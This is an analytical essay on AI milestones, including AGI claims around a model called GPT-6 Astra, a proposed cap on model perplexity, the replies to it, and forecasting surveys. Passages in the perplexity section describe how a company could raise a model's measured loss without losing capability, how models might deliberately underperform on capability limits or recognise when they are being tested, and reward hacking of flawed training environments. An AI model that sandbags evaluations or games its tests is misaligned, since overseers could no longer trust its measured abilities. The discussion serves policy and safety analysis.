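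A critic who cited machines' poor chess as proof that they couldn't think has to count good chess as at least some evidence that they can. Hofstadter does fairly well by this standard, since he openly gave up his claim about chess before Deep Blue won a match. But chess programs were already very strong by then, so his change of mind was partly a response to their success.

People who announce milestones can move the goalposts too, by bringing them closer.

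### The AGI era

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era. He said that in a few years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time, and added, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

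Much of the later argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize recorded these scores for Astra and its successor.

| Date | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Under OpenAI's view of test set-ups, the right-hand column is the fair one. Independent researchers and benchmark creators took the opposite view, according to Live Science, and warned that Astra's records relied on heavily optimised prompts rather than general intelligence.

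"Prompt optimisation" is not a very good description of the ARC-AGI-3 result. The adapted software helped the model remember the game so far but didn't tell it the rules, and the people who set the human baseline could also rely on memory. So the capability claim seems sound for the model and software together.

The critics' argument is stronger for the standard score, where the model had only its own notes. Choosing what to remember is a large part of coping with an unfamiliar situation, and Astra scored 37 points lower without its makers' software to do this for it. By November the gap between the adapted and standard scores had shrunk to about 30 points. The standard set-up is also the only one that could show much improvement between the two models, because the adapted score could rise by only another tenth of a point.

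On the main point, the sceptics were not moving the goalposts. In December 2024, after an OpenAI model did well on the first version of the ARC tests, their creator, François Chollet, wrote that passing it would not amount to AGI. He said AGI would have arrived when it became impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He stated that criterion in advance, and checking whether it has been met requires trying to write a new set of games, because no score on a fixed set can show it.

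OpenAI's side is less consistent. The charter defines AGI in terms of work, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test work, and OpenAI gave no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. Brockman may still be right about how people will date AGI's arrival, but that would depend on what Astra and its successors could do in offices and laboratories. Marcus's doubts about real-world tasks are at least about the right kind of evidence.

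### The AGI clause

For OpenAI and its largest early backer, the word had a price. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI said the money would support building AGI. Scientific American describes the terms that the companies agreed on 28 October 2025:

- Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology, and the right to use it first in products, until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI.
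- A panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration.
- Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models made after AGI.

The panel addressed a conflict of interest. A declaration would free OpenAI from some of its obligations, so OpenAI had a reason to make it early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. The rights through 2032 also reduced this conflict by limiting how much either company could win or lose from the declaration.

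The terms, as Scientific American describes them, did not tie AGI to a benchmark. This left the panel with a very hard question, since experts could argue for years about "most economically valuable work". But a named score would probably have been worse, because OpenAI could have trained a model for that test, and the companies would then have fought over the set-up. Astra, for example, has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, and whether it met a contract's 90% threshold would have depended on who wrote the software that kept the notes.

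### Risk levels and training thresholds

AI companies also write thresholds into their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in fields such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

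The levels are descriptions in words, for instance of how much a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company's own staff use test scores as evidence to judge whether a model has reached a level. In May 2025, after inconclusive tests, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter of its safety standards then in use. It had not established that the model needed that standard, but could no longer rule it out. Acting as if a model has reached a level when this is uncertain is sensible if a mistake could be catastrophic. It also prevents a company from avoiding the safeguards just by leaving a test unfinished. But the company still decides how much doubt is enough, and a rival or a regulator may find that decision hard to check.

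Legislators have preferred to base rules on the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to count than performance on a benchmark. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of $10^{26}$. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objected that such laws largely assume that companies make AI more capable by making models bigger in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He pointed to signs that companies were improving AI in other ways.

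Figures from Anthropic support the objection. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Some of the world's best models therefore fell below California's threshold. The European threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

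### The proposal to cap perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a threshold based on what a model has learned instead of how much computing went into it. On 22 November its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should adopt *perplexity* as a shared measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point they assign a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. One looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages them:

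$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

$L$ is the log-perplexity, also called the *loss*. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the loss, and the perplexity is $e^{1.39}$, or 4. A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have the same perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

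OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-3.5 typically assigned the right token a probability of about 37%, compared with 47% for the model at 0.76, and a model at 0.70 would assign it 50%.

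Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. As an example of a sufficient advance, he gave a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. On 30 November Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their proposal as allowing the limits to loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and requiring a developer to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not give a number for the first limit, say who would check compliance or propose any penalty.

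#### Why perplexity is attractive

Perplexity avoids some of the problems with ordinary benchmarks because it has no human baseline to dispute and doesn't reach a maximum score after a few months. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. It also falls when a company finds a better training method, an improvement that a limit on computing power would not capture.

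But nobody knew in advance what a model would be able to do at a given loss. The CASP organisers could relate a score of 90 to experimental error, so that threshold had a meaning before AlphaFold reached it. A loss of 0.76 acquired one only after a model at that level had done new mathematics. Pachocki says he doesn't know which capabilities will appear around 0.70. A limit there may be a reasonable precaution, but it would be set at a round number, not at a known danger.

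#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. He objected to using loss as a limit mainly because it leaves out the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as they want.

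He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) both give the figures.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a lower bound on a model's capability, not an upper bound. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) supports this over a longer period, pointing out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models improved enormously. Loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would constrain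 new models more now than in 2024.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* looked at reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of all downloadable reasoning models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies neatly to them, and companies under a cap would presumably put more effort into reinforcement learning than they did without one.

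#### Comparing companies

Even an honest comparison between companies is difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. For example, two models might each give the next word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its average loss per token is 0.69. The second model looks much closer to the limit, although its prediction is no better.

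A fairly simple solution to this problem is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens and to test everyone on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think an outside body could easily assemble a shared dataset.

#### Why a limit invites gaming

Until November 2026, perplexity was a measurement for engineers, and a company that misreported it internally would only have misled its own researchers. Loss and ability tended to improve together because both came from better training, and nobody gained by separating them. Under a cap, a company does gain if it can make its perplexity look worse while keeping the model just as good, because it may continue where its rivals have to stop. Companies are therefore tempted to make their models look weaker, whereas benchmarks usually tempt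 them to inflate their scores, as Meta's team did with Llama 4.

A developer could easily raise a model's perplexity without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, and since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that at once, but they might miss a less obvious change, such as cutting every probability by a tenth and spreading the difference evenly across the whole vocabulary. The model's first choice of token would stay the same, so it could write the same text. Yet its loss would rise by about 0.1, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

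Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors who can read a company's training code and data and try to draw out abilities that the company has hidden. Even these auditors would find some cases hard, because a company might have good reasons to change the tokens its model uses, or to train the model to predict several tokens at once, and either change might also raise the model's loss.

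A company could also obey the limit but shift its effort to whatever the limit doesn't measure. Kaplan worries that this would mean more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage of training. A model rewarded for passing flawed tests can learn to exploit the flaws, and according to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic has an interest in which of its methods a rival's proposal would restrict, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

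Another drawback is that, if the limit works, researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that their companies couldn't fully use. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that left the agreement, or stole those methods, could then advance very quickly. They would still support the limit, because the delay gives more time and an agreed standard is easier to amend than to create. They also consider a number harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe. That seems right if an independent body does the measuring, as in DARPA's contests, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't have one yet.

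Kaplan would track loss alongside a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants external auditors inside the companies. His capability score would have caught o3, but a model can stay under a limit based on that score by doing badly on purpose. Pachocki expects models near 0.70 to be better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make deliberate underperformance harder to detect.

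On the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a rule that does not depend on a score. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). A waiting period is much harder to game than a loss, although the company still has to decide which of its models count as frontier models.

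## Forecasts of crossings and of their consequences

A limit on perplexity relies on a guess about what models will be able to do at a given loss. Researchers have been collecting and scoring such guesses for about ten years. These forecasts are useful evidence about milestones because they record what people expected before a result.

The forecasts by Simon and Newell in 1958 and by Hinton in 2016 were the views of one or two people. In newer studies, researchers ask dozens or thousands of people for probabilities and dates, which others can check. Some questions are about a crossing and others are about its consequences. A *conditional forecast* connects the two by giving the probability of a consequence assuming the crossing has happened.

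### Surveys of AI authors

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two surveys of people who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778. Many of the questions repeated those of a 2016 survey.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. The tasks included folding laundry, coding a payment website, and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Each respondent considered four tasks and gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

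The respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier predicted dates in 2023. But 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had later predicted dates than respondents gave them in 2016, so expectations had not moved steadily in one direction.

These forecasts are difficult to score because a laboratory may be able to build something but never do so. The clearest case of a milestone that came early is in mathematics. Solving a Millennium Prize problem was among the few tasks that the 2023 respondents expected only after the mid-2030s. In 2026, AI models produced solutions to two of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, though a mathematician guided the work on the second for months. Changes between the surveys hint at which milestones were late.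 Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons, but an earlier date for AI researchers.

#### All tasks and all occupations

The surveys also had separate questions about when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could do the same for every *occupation*. The table gives the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance of each.

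| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point out that just before the occupation question, respondents had considered four particular jobs and tried to name one that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of the hardest cases.

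A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave a year for each listed probability, and the other half gave a probability for each listed year. For the question about every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

With effects this big, a single date from such a survey means very little. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. In 2023, even the group that expected slower progress gave 34 years, less than the 37 years that the two groups combined gave in 2022.

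*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers moved their AGI forecast to 2047 because of real progress or because of an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. A real change of mind seems the better explanation. The 2047 date was 24 years away, which fits the habit, but these researchers' forecasts from 2016 and 2022 were 45 and 38 years away, so they hadn't been following it before.

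### The 2022 tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and could then revise their forecasts.

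By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
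| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One result that the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance would not prove much. Their figures would put the chance of all four results at about 1 in 32,000 if the results were independent. They weren't, because better language models raised all four scores, but the superforecasters had clearly misjudged the pace of progress.

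Forecasters had underestimated progress before. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best score on MATH in the middle of 2022. The forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that he then made his own forecasts for 2023, and both results fell comfortably within his range. It also looks at the tournament's early forecasts for 2024, in which superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55%. Google's Minerva model reached 50% in the summer of 2022, and some of the experts' advantage may have come from hearing about it in time.

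Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not beat extending the trend. This result is about forecasting in general. Many of the questions concerned unlikely disasters, where predicting no change is nearly always right, but the same rule would have done very badly on MATH.

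The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So they were not generally pessimistic about technology. A record on MATH takes one model and one test run, whereas somebody has to pay for and build a carbon capture plant. Most of the economic consequences that people predict from a crossing also tend to require investment and building.

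### The expert panel and its early results

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Because the institute can survey the same people again, a shift in the answers is more likely to mean that people changed their minds than that the sample changed.

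Most of the forecasts are for 2030 or later, but a few already have outcomes or are close to one.

| Question | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
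| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | Probable parity in July 2026 |
| AI gives substantial help in solving a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 | Solutions in September and November 2026 |

All four outcomes came earlier than the experts expected or look likely to do so. The coding result is the weakest evidence of the four. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* noted that the set had only 15 problems, so OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five.

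The mathematics forecast was less wrong than it looks, since the experts thought a solution by 2040 was more likely than not. But a 60% chance spread evenly over fifteen years is 4% a year, and the first solution arrived roughly a year after the survey.

The second row of the table covers a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI models. The measure expresses a task's difficulty as the time a human expert would need to complete it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records that the best model had a result of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

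#### Superforecasters as the human baseline

ForecastBench measures how well AI systems predict real events and compares their scores with those of superforecasters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger mention a 2025 disagreement about when AI would match superforecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Superforecasters later gave a median date of 2028 for AI to beat the superforecasters' score on the benchmark.

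In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets and similar platforms, which require more judgement than questions about a data series. Cowen seems to have been right, but the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every year, because the superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024 and AI systems now answer different ones.

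Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an obvious interest in the matter, disputes the result. In *Not So Fast*, it complains that many of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are data questions too. Its main objection predates the result, so it can't be an excuse invented afterwards. In February, months before parity, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quoted panel members who expected AI to pass the line soon and thought it would mean little. They cited the old baseline, the data-heavy questions, and the large number of systems entered, one of which would eventually pass by luck.

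#### Expectations about society

The panel's views on AI's effect on society changed much less than the scores did. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by Silver, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

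One explanation is that the experts had already allowed for rapid progress. This can only be part of the explanation, because they had been underestimating scores in the meantime. They probably also regard a benchmark score as weak evidence about society.

The experts thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive this century, and their median date, assuming it does, was 2050. The question defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all of the useful non-physical work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts had to predict when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, so their answers are partly guesses about other people's opinions. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had already revised its launch report after readers noticed that it presented similar predictions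 about the panel's future verdict as ordinary probabilities.

### Right about scores, wrong about revenue

In a survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, 421 forecasters predicted where both benchmark scores and their consequences would stand at the end of 2025. All but one of the questions now have answers, and Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

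| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
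| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks, except for Cybench. Some of them had assumed that companies would not publish high scores on it because of the obvious dangers in cybersecurity. The near-perfect figure for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. Epoch AI found that forecasts made before this were about 30% too low and later ones about 10% too high.

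Revenue was nearly double the forecast. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Forecasters could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the true figure. The true figure fell inside 58% of the revenue ranges, compared with 70% to 87% of the benchmark ranges.

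Forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings were partly right. The median forecaster correctly thought it likely that OpenAI would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own, but gave only a 30% chance that it would raise the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to High, which it did. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give real help to people without much training.

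The forecasters predicted the scores roughly correctly but misjudged how much money companies would make and how worried the public would become. These two errors went in opposite directions. If forecasters had only underestimated the effects of a given score, both forecasts would have been too low. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects, which is surely true of public concern. But the survey included a revenue figure and past growth was public, so I would not expect more data alone to fix the problem.

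The respondents were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their low revenue forecast is more striking because one would expect such people to overestimate AI's commercial success. Their high forecast for public concern is easier to understand, since they were worried themselves.

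People who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about benchmarks than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, too, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Accuracy in predicting next year's scores is therefore of little help in deciding whose forecasts for the 2030s to trust.

### Forecasts conditional on a crossing

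Someone who makes an impact claim believes that a consequence $C$ is more probable once a crossing $X$ has happened. Conditional forecasts measure how much more probable people think it is. There is a limit to how large the increase can be:

$$P(C \mid X) \le \frac{P(C)}{P(X)}$$

If a forecaster gives the crossing a 90% chance and the consequence a 20% chance, news of the crossing can raise the 20% to at most 22%. A crossing that everybody expects therefore provides almost no information about what comes next, even if it is impressive.

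#### Automating AI research

In a 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight people with experience in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Tripling meant that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, counting both extra computing power and better methods. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

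The superforecasters and experts then made forecasts that assumed various test results. Scores above the human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take a person about a day, hardly changed either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. When they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median stayed almost the same, at 20.5%.

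The two groups therefore nearly agreed on what the harder test would show about AI progress, but they disagreed about how faster progress would affect the world. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even on the assumption that progress had become three or ten times as fast. These medians could easily have been different, because there were only 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

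#### The economy

A much larger study found the same kind of disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The 69 economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

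The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% when no scenario was assumed. In the rapid scenario, the forecast for 2050 was 3.5%, and the share of adults working or looking for work was expected to fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall. These are big changes, but the United States has seen growth of 3.5% before. The economists were also very unsure. Their typical 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario was 1% to 7%.

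The rapid scenario goes far beyond what any benchmark measures. Economists who think even this would add only one percentage point to growth can't think a record on a single test is a sign of upheaval. They expected so small an effect mainly because new technologies take time to change the economy. Several pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after coming into wide use.

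Karger and colleagues also found that the disagreement about the long run was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. More crossings could settle the question of timing without resolving most of the disagreement.

The expert panel has made similar forecasts about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The median expert also gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

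#### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Only one set of conditional forecasts concerns a specific crossing that has since happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median for 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

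Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, which by the experts' own reasoning meant the risk was five times what they had thought.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not follow this reasoning through. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The sample was different, and some participants may not have known about o3 or may have trusted the companies' safeguards. Forecasters may also call a hypothetical result alarming but leave their estimates unchanged when it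 occurs.

The 77 forecasters also predicted the outcome of a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had AI models.

| Group | Median forecast of success at all three main tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models | 27% | 5.2% |

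The forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with AI. Superforecasters were the closest, at 16%. The trial had only about four successes with AI and five without, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025.

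A model that matched expert virologists on a written test gave beginners no measurable help with laboratory work. When the forecasters learned this, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

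## Benchmark scores compared with performance at real work

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had equalled or beaten professionals on 84.9% of the tasks in GDPval, a test built from office work. By July, human evaluators had judged the same model's work on the 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and found 6.3% of it good enough. This gap is harder to understand than the failure of a written virology test to predict how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, because GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both consist of real work and both compare the model with a professional.

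### Two tests made from professional work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and a typical one takes a professional about seven hours. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a person, and ranks them, which gives the model a win, a tie or a loss.

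The best-known GDPval figures count ties as successes, which makes human level easier to reach. Suppose a model wins 30% of its comparisons, ties 25% and loses 45%. It scores 55%, although it loses more often than it wins. Counting ties mattered more when models were near human level than it does now. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025 (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*), and GPT-5.5 later scored about 85%, losing only about 15% of its comparisons.

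OpenAI's launches of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no new comparison with professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) used GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval that rates models on an Elo scale like the one in chess. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748, so by the standard Elo formula an evaluator would prefer Fable's work about 52% of the time. These ratings are useful for choosing a model, but they include no human baseline.

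The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index. The Decoder reported that they collected projects worth $144,000 in total from 358 freelancers. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Evaluators compare a model's work on each project with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

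| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best system at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5, which is its rate on the 218 projects tested before American export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed the remaining 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

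The kind of work explains much of the difference between the two tests. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit a language model. The Remote Labor Index also includes animation, audio, architecture and 3D design. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a picture of its 3D model, which was misshapen.

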